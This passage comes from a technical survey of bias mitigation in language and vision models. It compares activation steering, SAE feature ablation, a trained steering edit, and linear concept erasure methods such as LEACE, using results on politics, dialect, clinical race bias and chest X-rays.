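Prompts had side effects too. Durmus and colleagues told the model to hold particular views on abortion, then asked it about immigration. Changing the prompt from generally supporting abortion rights to generally opposing abortion raised anti-abortion answers from 13% to 83% and anti-immigration answers from 16% to 51%. The side effect was half as large as the intended effect, compared with slightly less than half for the pro-life feature.

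This comparison helps explain the political side effects. People who oppose abortion are also more likely to oppose immigration, and a model trained on their writing will probably learn the connection. Steering and prompting may both activate it. The link between gender awareness and age bias is harder to explain this way. Durmus and colleagues tried only five prompts per topic and did not compare prompting with steering on BBQ.

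### Why a feature's label does not predict its effect

Anthropic's main lesson was that you can't tell how a feature affects the model's output from the texts that activate it. People usually label features from those texts, which show only when the SAE detects the feature. The SAE detects a feature with one direction and rebuilds the activation with another. Steering adds the second direction, and its effect depends on how later layers use it, which SAE training doesn't normally take into account. A feature that responds to discussions of sexism may respond equally to sexist remarks and to criticism of them, so you can't tell from its label which way it will push the model.

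Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) turned this distinction into two scores in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. Both use the words that a feature's direction would make more likely if decoded directly. The *input score* measures how well these words match the text that activates the feature, and the *output score* how well they match the text the model generates when the feature is turned up. In Gemma-2 models, features with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores worked relatively poorly, even when they looked relevant to the concept.

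*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found a similar problem with ranking features by how closely they correlate with a behaviour. The highest-ranked features were not the best set for steering, partly because an SAE can split a concept into several features and the ranking can miss some of them.

### Choosing features by effect or by correlation

Shan and Mueller directly compared the two ways of choosing features, using ablation instead of steering. They gave Gemma-2-9B lists of eight words and asked it to write a race or gender after each one. Some lists contained first names, for which the researchers had correct labels, and others contained professions, for which any consistent answer is a stereotype. This let them check whether an edit removes stereotypes while leaving the model able to recognise that, for example, Ming is probably an Asian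 name.

Shan and Mueller chose features by two methods and ablated the top 100 per layer with each. The first method ranked features by their estimated effect on the answer, much as SHIFT did for the occupation classifier, and the second by how closely their strength correlated with the demographic label.

They measured profession bias with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

bias = Σ P(c) log(P(c) / R(c)),

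where P(c) is how often the model gives a profession the label c, and R(c) is how often it would if it used all labels equally. The bias is zero when the two match.

| Features chosen from | Chosen by | Accuracy on names (%) | Profession bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, unedited | – | 94.9 | 0.910 |
| Race of names | Effect | 92.9 | 0.599 |
| Race of names | Correlation | 95.2 | 1.125 |
| Race of professions | Effect | 94.3 | 0.700 |
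| Race of professions | Correlation | 81.1 | 1.011 |
| Gender, unedited | – | 87.3 | 0.686 |
| Gender of names | Effect | 88.0 | 0.644 |
| Gender of names | Correlation | 87.5 | 0.656 |
| Gender of professions | Effect | 87.3 | 0.662 |
| Gender of professions | Correlation | 87.6 | 0.690 |

For race, choosing features by effect was clearly better than choosing them by correlation. It cut bias by up to 34% and lowered accuracy on names by two points. Choosing by correlation increased bias both times, and once also made the model much worse at recognising race from names. Neither method achieved much for gender.

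The features with the largest effects responded to technical terms, dates, computer code and academic writing, rather than to anything obviously demographic. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model uses formal language as a proxy for competence, which it then associates with particular groups. Another possible explanation is that these features help the model produce an orderly list, and that ablating them makes its answers more random. This would lower the bias score because random labels are evenly spread. Ablating features chosen by effect did make the output less fluent, raising its perplexity (a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text) by 30% on average. But for the best race edit, perplexity rose only 3.4% and the model still got 93% of names right, so randomness probably doesn't fully explain the drop in bias.

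The average also hides differences between professions. The best race edit greatly reduced bias for sheriffs and engineers but increased it for janitors and carpenters.

For education, the ranking of the two methods reversed. Shan and Mueller asked which qualification each profession requires and compared the answers with US labour statistics. Ablating features chosen by effect raised the divergence from 1.692 to 2.969, because the model output "Bachelor" for almost every profession. Ablating features chosen by correlation lowered it to 1.172 but made some answers worse. The unedited model always gave a doctorate as the requirement for lawyers, which is right for the United States, where the standard law degree counts as one. After the edit, it gave that answer only 43% of the time.

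The race result also depended on the format. When the model had to write the label before the word instead of after it, every race edit increased racial bias. Nguyen and Tan had a similar problem when they changed an applicant's profile from prose to a list.

Results were better on Winogender, a more natural test in which the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. In a third of its sentences, the answer goes against a stereotype about an occupation. Accuracy on those sentences rose from 69.6% to 79.6% with gender features chosen by effect and to 78.6% with features chosen by correlation. The two methods did about equally well here, so choosing features by effect has good support for race but not for every kind of bias.

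### How common are side effects?

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured side effects much more systematically. They steered three open-weight models towards about 50 behaviours, such as thoroughness and initiative, and had another model score the resulting text for 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a significant side effect. The typical size was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions.

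A single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers explained about 64% of the variation in these effects, so part of the effect of many seemingly unrelated edits is to make the model say more or less.

Developers can't reliably predict side effects by checking whether two concepts have similar directions. Ong and colleagues found that similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects. The similarity between two concepts is the same whichever one is steered, so it can't correctly predict both effects when they have opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, for instance, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs.

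The proposed alternative learns from unedited text how a change in one layer spreads to a later one, then uses a linear probe to estimate the effect on each behaviour. For the major side effects it flagged, it correctly predicted 68% to 78% of the time whether the behaviour would increase or decrease. This is accurate enough to help choose what to test, but the tests are still necessary.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, compared five editing methods and their side effects on safety in three models, with BBQ among the targets. The two that worked best against bias were directional ablation, which removes an activation's component along a direction, and affine concept editing, which Karvonen and Marks used on résumés. The other three methods add a direction, as Anthropic did. All five had substantial side effects. For example, edits meant to reduce false statements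 shifted political answers by up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another.

### Does steering beat a prompt?

A developer could instead ask the model to behave differently, so steering's side effects are justified only if it has some advantage over prompting. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) compared prompting with Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that turns a plain-language request into a set of SAE feature edits. They asked two Llama models to answer MMLU questions in 14 styles, such as "humorous" or "diplomatic".

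| Model | Method | Style (out of 5) | Coherence (out of 5) | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Prompt | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2 |
| Llama 8B | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3 |
| Llama 70B | Prompt | 3.11 | 4.94 | 86.9 |
| Llama 70B | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4 |

Steering produced more of the requested style, but it lowered accuracy by 13 to 20 points and made the smaller model barely coherent. Sprejer and colleagues tested only the tool's default strength. Claude's accuracy fell sharply outside the range from −5 to 5, so a weaker setting might have done much less damage.

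*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by testing a range of strengths wherever a method allowed it. It compared 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models, measuring how clearly the text expressed a requested concept and averaging 11 kinds of side effect, including bias on BBQ. Some steering methods expressed the concept more strongly than a good prompt, but all of these also had more side effects. Methods that learned their edit through training generally had better trade-offs than those that took a direction straight from the activations or from an SAE.

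These tests involve adding a style or topic, which is easy to request in a prompt. But the models that screened résumés remained biased when the prompt told them not to discriminate, so steering could still be worthwhile where instructions fail.

### Training an edit to reduce bias

Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *DSO*, trained an edit specifically to remove occupational stereotypes. They showed two photographs, one of a man and one of a woman with the same job, to models that can process images, and asked questions such as "Who is the doctor?" A fair model should choose each person half the time. For each occupation, they subtracted the share of answers that went against the stereotype from the share that followed it, then averaged the absolute values of these differences across occupations.

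Ignoring the sign of each gap matters because a model that always picked the man would follow the stereotype for doctors and contradict it for nurses, and the two gaps would cancel out if their signs were kept. Ordinary steering can cause this problem. On Gemma-3-12B, adding a fixed direction reduced the overall stereotype gap from 18.3% to 8.2% but raised the average gap per occupation from 26.5% to 30.9%.

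DSO instead changes an activation h to

h′ = h + λ(a ⊙ h + b),

where ⊙ multiplies number by number, a and b are learned, and λ sets the strength. Because of the term with a, the edit depends on the input, unlike a fixed push. The model learns a and b through reinforcement learning. An answer earns −1 if it goes the way the model currently leans for that occupation and +1 otherwise, so training pushes doctors and nurses in whichever direction each needs. A penalty keeps most of the changes at zero, and a limit on how far the model's outputs may drift protects its other abilities.

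On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a mild edit (λ = 0.2) reduced the average gap from 25.8% to 15.4%, while accuracy on pairs with a right answer fell only from 96.5% to 95.7%. At full strength the gap was 8.7%, but accuracy dropped to 80.0%.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also tested text-only models on sentences with pronouns. The bias nearly disappeared, but there was a drawback that the accuracy column alone does not show.

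| Model | λ | Average gap per occupation (%) | Accuracy (%) | "Don't know" (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Unedited | 60.4 | 88.5 | 13.6 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.6 | 21.5 | 99.9 | 30.2 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1 | 5.9 | 99.7 | 45.6 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unedited | 53.5 | 97.8 | 10.9 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.4 | 34.1 | 99.8 | 10.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6.6 | 99.9 | 17.9 | 71.6 |

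Accuracy and the "don't know" rate are both measured on sentences with a clear answer. A model can't be right 99.7% of the time and say "don't know" 45.6% of the time, so the accuracy figures must exclude the "don't know" answers. If those count as failures, the smaller model went from about 76% correct to 54%, and the larger one from 87% to 82%. The full-strength edit looks good for the larger model and rather poor for the smaller one. The reward is also nearly the same as the bias measure, so large improvements on that measure are expected. The method treats gender as binary, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test it on race or age.

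### Steering against dialect bias

Adding a fixed direction makes more sense when the bias always points the same way. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes one such bias. Five of six open-weight models preferred to continue a tweet beginning "But I ain't doing no dishes" with "I'm going to stay in my room" rather than "Imma stay in my room". The models drift towards Standard American English even when the user writes in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar and over 30 million speakers.

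To find the direction, the researchers took 7,000 tweets in the dialect, used a language model to translate them into standard English, and averaged the difference in activations between the two versions. They then scrambled the dialect words and restored one layer's original activation at a time to see which layers most strengthened the preference for a matching continuation. To steer the model, they add the direction at the four most important layers, giving more weight to the more important ones.

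When the context was in dialect, the models chose the dialect continuation 30% to 44% of the time without steering. Steering raised this to between 50% and 66%, a gain of 18 to 24 points for each model. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, gained 6 to 12 points, and prompting also did worse than steering. When the context was in standard English, the models' choices changed by less than 3 points. Accuracy on MMLU and a set of maths problems changed by at most 2.5 points, within sampling error.

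Steering also made the models more consistent in classifying tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Phi-4 originally gave both versions of a tweet the same label 74% of the time, and steering raised this to 86%.

Three native speakers on the research team compared steered and unsteered continuations without knowing which was which. They judged the steered text a better match for the dialect in 73% of cases and the unsteered text in 10%. They flagged the steered text as exaggerated in 5% of cases and the unsteered text in 35%, which eases the worry that steering would produce a caricature.

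Gemma-3's baseline warrants caution. The unedited model chose the dialect continuation 63% of the time in the initial audit but only 43% of the time in the later steering test, a difference larger than the gain from steering. The two tests used different subsets of the tweets, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap, and Phi-4's results were almost the same in both.

After steering, the models still chose standard English in a third to a half of the dialect contexts. But users may not want stronger steering. The researchers cite earlier work in which Black users wanted to choose when a model uses the dialect, so an adjustable setting would suit them better than a permanent change.

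## Deleting race features from language models that read clinical notes

A patient's race may affect a language model's answer about a clinical note even when race is irrelevant to the question. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used SAE features to look for such effects in Google's Gemma 2 models, then tried to remove them by ablation, as SHIFT does. Ablation worked fairly well when the model invented a patient but hardly at all when it assessed a realistic case.

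### A race feature that also responds to prison

The notes are discharge summaries from MIMIC, a public collection of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. Only 4.3% of the summaries mention the patient's race, but the hospital recorded it separately. Ahsan and Wallace ran the notes through the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They used the strengths of the SAE features in a middle layer to train a classifier to predict whether a patient was Black or white.

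In both models, the most predictive feature responded to the term "African American". It also responded to cocaine use, gunshots and incarceration. A similar feature in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, responded to a note about a patient whose son was in prison.

A feature can predict race without representing it. The other features in the top five responded to things like dementia, family relationships and patients' dealings with staff, which may simply be more common among Black or white patients at this hospital. The "African American" feature is more worrying because it responds to both the name of the group and the stereotypes, which suggests the model associates the two.

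### Turning the feature up

Ahsan and Wallace next strengthened this feature while the models read notes, and they asked the models whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in one model and 80 in the other. The models never mentioned race when they wrote out their reasoning, so a doctor reading the explanation would not have noticed the problem.

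Steering the race feature doesn't measure the effect of race alone, because the feature also represents prison and cocaine. Turning it up may make the model treat the patient as someone with a criminal record. Steering can also push a feature far beyond its normal strength, so a large response shows that the feature can change the answer, not that it usually does.

### Deleting the feature from invented patients

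Language models can write practice cases for medical students, but they tend to exaggerate real differences between groups. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 made the patient a woman in 97% of its rheumatoid arthritis cases, though only about two-thirds of people with the disease are women.

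When Ahsan and Wallace asked Gemma for patients with a history of cocaine abuse, 88% of them were Black. Ablating the race feature lowered this to 46%, compared with 64% for a prompt asking the model to avoid demographics that only reflect stereotypes.

Ideally, the share would match the real patient population, and 46% may still be too high. *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)* (Xing and Gouliev, 2026) compared patients invented by five widely used models with US disease statistics and found that all five models got the racial mix wrong, though GPT-4.1 came closest.

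### Deleting race features from realistic decisions

For a harder test, Ahsan and Wallace added a word to hospital notes identifying the patient as African-American or white. They then asked a language model whether the patient was at risk of cocaine abuse, gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy) or uterine fibroids (benign growths in the womb). They also used Q-Pain, a set of written cases in which every patient should receive pain medication. Each case states the patient's race and gives a first name that suggests it.

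They measured the model's answer by its margin,

margin = logit("Yes") − logit("No"),

where a logit is the model's raw score for a word. The racial gap is the average margin for Black patients minus the average for white patients. If a white patient had a 50% chance of a "yes", a gap of 0.15 would give the matching Black patient 54%, and a gap of 0.51 would give 62%.

This time they ablated every feature they could find whose description concerned race or ethnicity, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one.

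| Task | Model | Racial gap before the edit | Change in margin, one layer edited (%) | Change in margin, five layers edited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 0.18 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Pain medication | 2B | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 0.51 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Pain medication | 9B | −0.20 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

All five gaps were statistically significant. In the pain cases, the larger model was less likely to recommend treatment for Black patients, which is also the usual pattern among human doctors, but the smaller model was more likely to.

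The percentages make the edit look slightly worse than it was, because the racial gap can be a small part of the margin. If the margin were 5 for a Black patient and 4.85 for a white one, removing the entire gap would change the Black patient's margin by only 3%. The gaps themselves are a better test, but ablation barely changed them either. It reduced the gap by 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for gestational hypertension, and made no difference in the other three tasks.

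Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the gap in four of the five tasks. In the fifth, cocaine abuse, the model overcorrected and became more likely to output "yes" for white patients.

Other prompts about fairness can backfire by leading models to invent details about patients. *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (2026) added a sentence about equity to medical questions that gave no demographic details. All 47 models tested sometimes made up details such as the patient's race or access to care, and in some cases this changed the recommended answer.

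### Why ablation failed on realistic cases

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is fairly localised in simple tasks but spread out and entangled with clinical concepts in realistic ones. If so, deleting only the obvious race features would leave much of the information about race in the model, while deleting the clinical features too would make the model worse at medicine. Someone would also have to decide whether a feature for, say, drug use was standing in for race, which the SAE was supposed to make clear.

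This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it directly. The tasks also differ in where race appears. When the model invents a case, it writes the patient's race itself, so deleting a feature that makes it write "African American" makes those words rarer. In a risk assessment, race is already in the question, and the edit has to stop the model from using something it has read. The feature that helps produce a word may not be the one through which that word affects a judgement about fibroids.

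The edit may also have been in the wrong layers. Ahsan and colleagues changed the race of invented patients by *activation patching*, which copies an activation from one prompt into another. In Gemma-2-9B, patching one layer produced the intended race in at most 24% of cases, but patching several neighbouring layers produced it in 91%. For gender, patching a single layer made 85% to 92% of the patients male. Race therefore seems to be spread over more layers than gender.

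Ahsan and Wallace checked for this by ablating race features in five layers, which didn't help. But the earliest of those layers was in the middle of the model, and Ahsan and colleagues had found that early layers also affected how another model, OLMo, handled race. By the middle layers, the model may already have used the word "African-American" to change how it represents the rest of the note. Karvonen and Marks edited every layer in their hiring experiments, without an SAE. Their method would be useful to try on these clinical tasks.

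Another possibility is that Ahsan and Wallace deleted the wrong features. They chose features by their descriptions, whereas SHIFT uses each feature's effect on the answer. None of the chosen features changed the margin by more than about 0.07. Shan and Mueller had found that the features with the most influence on racial stereotypes didn't look racial, and a search by description would miss those. None of the descriptions mentions first names, which also signal race in the pain cases.

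Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, had similar trouble finding race features in Gemma-3-12B when it assessed mortgage applications. The model treated applicants with Black and white names equally, but adding a large multiple of the average difference between the two groups' activations could reverse nearly all of its decisions in one direction. They could not trace this difference to specific SAE features, and suggest that race is spread over many features or that an SAE with about 16,000 features is too small to isolate it.

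SAEs can also lose clinical information. In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) trained SAEs on a small model of coded hospital records. Only 21% of the features reappeared when they repeated the training with different random seeds. They also predicted deaths from the first 48 hours of intensive care and measured how often a patient who died was ranked as higher risk than one who survived. The SAE features scored 0.836, the original activations 0.914, and a simple count of the codes in each record 0.864. If Gemma's SAEs lose information about race in the same way, deleting their features won't remove the information they missed.

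### How much of the gap is about race?

There may also have been less racial bias to remove than the gaps suggest. In *Compared to What?* (2026), Yang, Levy and colleagues, including Wallace, point out that language models often change their answers after any small edit to a prompt. On 919 medical exam questions, swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of answers, and paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1%. When they repeated an earlier analysis of Q-Pain, a harmless edit also had a significant effect in four of the five comparisons with a significant demographic effect.

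If part of the gap in Ahsan and Wallace's tasks is a reaction to the wording, we shouldn't expect deleting race features to remove that part. However, an instruction about race reduced most of the gaps, which suggests that race contributed at least partly to them. Comparing the gaps with those from harmless changes to the same notes would help show how much comes from wording and how much from race.

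### When race is medically relevant

Ahsan and Wallace reject demographic parity as a general goal because some diseases are more common in some groups. Gestational hypertension, for example, is more common among Black women, so flagging the same share of each group would miss some Black patients who need attention or falsely alarm some white ones.

This also makes the ideal gap hard to determine in some of their tasks. In the pain cases it should be zero, because every patient needs medication. For gestational hypertension, race may add information about risk that the rest of the note lacks, so part of the 0.18 gap could be justified, and removing all of it might make the predictions worse. Ideally, a developer would compare the predictions with patients' outcomes, but a test that only changes the race in a note doesn't allow this comparison.

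### Later tests on clinical data

Some 2026 experiments had more success, though on easier tasks. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, asked three models to guess patients' race from sentences that mentioned only a language or country, taken from real clinical notes. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. Hu and colleagues then reversed and amplified the neurons most closely associated with the wrong answer.

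Editing neurons for explicit labels such as "Asian" eliminated the most common error in all three models. At the mildest setting, the models then correctly classified 75% to 100% of the misclassified cases. Editing neurons for indirect clues, such as countries and languages, worked less well. The models had only three races to choose from, so suppressing the wrong one made the right one much more likely. As in the invented cases, the models' task was to identify race. Hu and colleagues did not test whether the edit would make a diagnosis or treatment fairer.

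In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) tested a model that predicts a young child's risk of a urinary tract infection. The model's input is a table of seven yes-or-no facts, including whether the child is Black. The researchers switched that entry, measured how one layer's activations changed, and used the difference to steer the model. This reduced the average effect of race on the predicted risk by 15.4 percentage points, but accuracy fell by 5.5 points.

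They also had a language model change any other facts that race might plausibly affect. Steering with the difference between the resulting new pairs left accuracy unchanged but reduced the effect of race, measured on those pairs, by only 2.1 points.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that steering mainly reduced the direct effect of race, not its effect through correlated facts. Their calculation doesn't quite show this. It separates the effect that passes through the edited layer from the effect that doesn't, and when they switched only the race entry, no correlated facts changed. So it is unclear whether steering would help with proxies for race, which matter much more in a clinical note than in a table with a column for race.

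### Using race features as a warning

A race feature might help people notice a problem even if deleting it doesn't fix the model. In Northeastern University's *New research decodes hidden bias in health care LLMs*, Ahsan describes a tool that would alert doctors when race was influencing a recommendation. A doctor could then decide whether race was medically relevant, which a general rule for deleting features can't determine.

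However, a simple alarm based on these features would be unreliable. It could go off for a white patient with a history of cocaine use, or for a note that mentions race where race has no effect on the answer. It could also miss real bias. Most of the racial gap remained after Ahsan and Wallace deleted the race features, so those features did not capture most of what caused it.

Medical images raise the same problem. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) found that many SAE features that predict eye diseases also predict a patient's age or sex, but cautioned that this alone doesn't show that the model relies on demographics. In one model, the strongest age feature from one set of eye photographs became one of the strongest glaucoma features in another set, where age and glaucoma were correlated. Such a feature could be detecting signs of ageing that are useless for diagnosis, or changes that accompany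 the disease.

SAEs may be more useful for suggesting biases to investigate. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses them to measure whether a model associates a concept more closely with one group than another, without test questions written for each group. The method suggested that a patient's insurance status could bias a diagnosis. But in Llama 3.1 8B, its rank correlation with standard bias tests ranged from 1.00 for one measure to −0.94 for another, so its findings still need a direct test. For insurance, that would mean changing only the patient's insurance status in real notes and checking whether the diagnosis changes more often than after a harmless paraphrase.

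## Erasing chest tubes from X-ray representations when tubes and diagnosis go together

Ahsan and Wallace suspected that deleting race features failed on realistic cases because race was entangled with clinical concepts. Chest X-rays are a simpler case of entanglement because the overlap can be counted. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs also show a tube. A classifier can learn to look for the tube, which doesn't help patients whose collapsed lung is still untreated. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to erase the tube from the data such classifiers use, and proved that complete linear erasure always has a drawback.

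### A privacy problem with the same mathematics

He and colleagues are concerned with privacy. Hospitals have begun to share *representations* of X-rays instead of the images themselves. A representation is a vector of numbers that an image model computes from an X-ray. A hospital might want others to detect collapsed lungs from these vectors without learning who has had a chest tube inserted.

The mathematics also applies to bias, because a classifier can only use an attribute that it can recover from its input. The proofs hold for any yes-or-no label and attribute, so a background or a protected attribute with two recorded values could take the place of the tube.

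The X-rays come from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand:

| | Tube | No tube | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 1,253 | 1,943 | 3,196 |
| No collapsed lung | 170 | 15,871 | 16,041 |
| Total | 1,423 | 17,814 | 19,237 |

A lung has collapsed in 1,253 / 1,423 ≈ 0.88 of the images with a tube and 1,943 / 17,814 ≈ 0.11 of the others. The difference between these shares measures the association:

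β = 0.88 − 0.11 ≈ 0.77.

It would be 0 if tubes and collapsed lungs were unrelated and 1 if they always went together.

The association is so strong that the diagnosis alone is a good predictor of whether a patient has a tube. He and colleagues measure how well a score predicts tubes with the AUROC (the area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a random patient with a tube gets a higher score than a random patient without one. Chance is 0.5, and the true diagnosis scores ½ + β/2, or 0.886. An edit that keeps the diagnosis readable can't prevent someone from predicting tubes this way, but it can avoid *conditional leakage*, the information about tubes that remains among patients with the same diagnosis.

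### From repeated projections to equal averages

*Linear erasure* changes representations so that no linear predictor can recover an attribute better than a constant guess. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, approached this with a loop called iterative nullspace projection. They train a linear classifier to predict the attribute, take the direction w that it uses, and remove that direction from every vector x:

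x′ = x − ((w · x) / (w · w)) w.

This makes the classifier useless, but a new one can often still detect the attribute, so the process repeats until linear classifiers do no better than guessing.

On word vectors, 35 rounds of the method reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-associated from female-associated words from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network still got 85.0% right, because the method removes only what a linear classifier can find. Removing ten learned directions reduced linear accuracy to 54.4%, compared with 80.7% after removing ten hand-picked directions, which were differences between pairs such as "he" and "she".

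The method reduced accuracy much more when the attribute was associated with the label. Ravfogel and colleagues classified tweets as happy or sad and tried to erase whether they were in African American English. When both dialects were equally common in each class, erasure lowered accuracy from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African American English, it lowered accuracy from 84% to 67%. Dialect was presumably a useful clue in the skewed test data, so some loss was expected, but 67% is also well below the 75% on balanced data.

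Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced the loop with a formula. They proved that no linear predictor can recover an attribute from a representation if and only if every group has the same average vector. A linear score's average over a group equals its value at the group's average vector, so if the groups share that vector, every linear score has the same average in each group. Under any convex loss (the usual kind for training linear models), a constant guess then does at least as well as any linear predictor. If the average vectors differ, a linear predictor can use the difference to beat the constant.

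For a yes-or-no attribute, their formula comes down to

x′ = x − δ × (δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ),

where δ is the difference between the two groups' averages, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary and vary together. The fraction estimates how far x leans towards one group. It differs by exactly 1 between the group averages, so subtracting that multiple of δ closes the gap.

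LEACE estimates which group x resembles mostly from the numbers that vary least, but it also corrects the noisier ones. Karvonen and Marks's edit to a midpoint can leave part of the difference between the groups' averages in those noisier numbers. Among linear edits that equalise the averages, LEACE also changes the vectors least, measured by mean squared distance.

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on the language model BERT's representations of biographies from 28 occupations. They measured the gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognised their true occupation. Erasing gender reduced the typical gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the classifier on the erased vectors, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. Across the whole dataset, the erased vectors had the same average for men and women, which prevents any linear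 predictor from detecting gender but evidently doesn't ensure equal treatment within an occupation.

### Why complete erasure has a price

The reason takes only a few lines of algebra. Take any linear score computed from the X-ray representations, and suppose that it has no conditional leakage in its averages. Patients with a collapsed lung then average g₁ whether or not they have a tube, and patients without one average g₀. Across all diagnoses, the averages are

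with a tube: 0.88g₁ + 0.12g₀,

without a tube: 0.11g₁ + 0.89g₀.

The score's averages with and without tubes differ by 0.77(g₁ − g₀). Linear erasure requires this difference to be zero, so g₁ must equal g₀, which means the score has the same average for sick and healthy lungs. A linear score that still separates the diagnoses on average after erasure must therefore also differ on average between patients with and without tubes who have the same diagnosis. In general the difference is β(g₁ − g₀), so this conflict arises whenever β is not zero.

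A perfect detector would output 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise. Its average score would be 0.88 for patients with tubes and 0.11 for the rest. Subtracting 0.77 from the score of every patient with a tube would make the averages equal, but a collapsed lung would then score 0.23 with a tube and 1 without. Anyone who knew the diagnosis could then tell from the score whether the patient had a tube. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would also miss all 1,253 collapsed lungs in images with tubes.

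This is the linear version of the conflict between demographic parity and equalised odds. Suppose a classifier satisfies equalised odds, so that in both groups it flags a share t of people with the condition and a share f of those without it. The overall shares it flags in the two groups differ by β(t − f). Demographic parity requires this difference to be zero, so either β = 0, meaning the groups have equal rates of the condition, or t = f, meaning the classifier's decisions are unrelated to the condition. In the earlier hiring example β was 0.2, so a perfect classifier, with t = 1 and f = 0, missed parity by 20 percentage points.

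The same problem would arise with race. If a disease is more common in one group, a linear risk score that erases race but still detects the disease must give that group lower scores than the other group for the same diagnosis, or separate that group's sick and healthy patients less well. According to He and colleagues, erasing race or sex from medical representations would suppress real differences in how common diseases are.

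If tubes and diagnoses were not associated, an edit could in principle hide the tube both overall and within each diagnosis, but hiding it overall would not guarantee hiding it within each diagnosis. Suppose tubes and diagnoses were assigned by independent fair coin flips, and a representation recorded only whether the two flips matched. The representation alone would not help predict whether a patient had a tube, but combined with the diagnosis it would always reveal the answer.

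### Estimating the cost

He and colleagues also derive a formula for how much accuracy a linear classifier should lose after erasure. AUROC measures how often the classifier scores a random patient with a collapsed lung above a random patient without one, and the effect of erasure depends on which of the two has a tube.

Suppose the AUROC is 0.90 when both patients have tubes or neither does. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, this means sick and healthy patients are about 1.81 standard deviations apart. Erasure has to lower the scores of patients with tubes by β times that distance, or 1.40. The gap between a treated collapsed lung and a healthy patient without a tube shrinks to 0.41, which gives an AUROC of about 0.62. In symbols, with Φ for the cumulative normal distribution and Δ for the original distance, this is

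AUROC = Φ((1 − β)Δ / √2).

The calculation for the other mixed pairs uses 1 + β instead.

| Patient with collapsed lung | Patient without | Share of pairs | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tube | No tube | 60.2% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Tube | No tube | 38.8% | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| No tube | Tube | 0.6% | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Tube | Tube | 0.4% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| All pairs | | 100% | 0.90 | 0.79 |

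This hypothetical example assumes that the separation between sick and healthy patients is equal in both groups, that erasure works perfectly, and that it leaves comparisons within each group unchanged. The loss is large because erasure worsens the comparison for common pairs and improves it only for rare ones.

### Erasing within each diagnosis

*Task-conditional LEACE* (TC-LEACE), He and colleagues' alternative, finds the average difference between patients with and without tubes separately for collapsed and healthy lungs, then removes both directions with the same method as LEACE. Within each diagnosis, patients with and without tubes then have the same average vector. The overall averages of the two groups still differ, but only because the groups have different proportions of collapsed lungs.

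Fitting the eraser requires a chest tube label and a diagnosis label for each training image. Once fitted, the eraser applies the same formula to every new X-ray, so nobody has to know the diagnosis beforehand.

Ravfogel and colleagues anticipated part of this in 2020. They noted that gender could be undetectable across a whole dataset but still detectable among, say, nurses. So in their classification experiments, they trained each round's gender classifier on people from one randomly chosen occupation.

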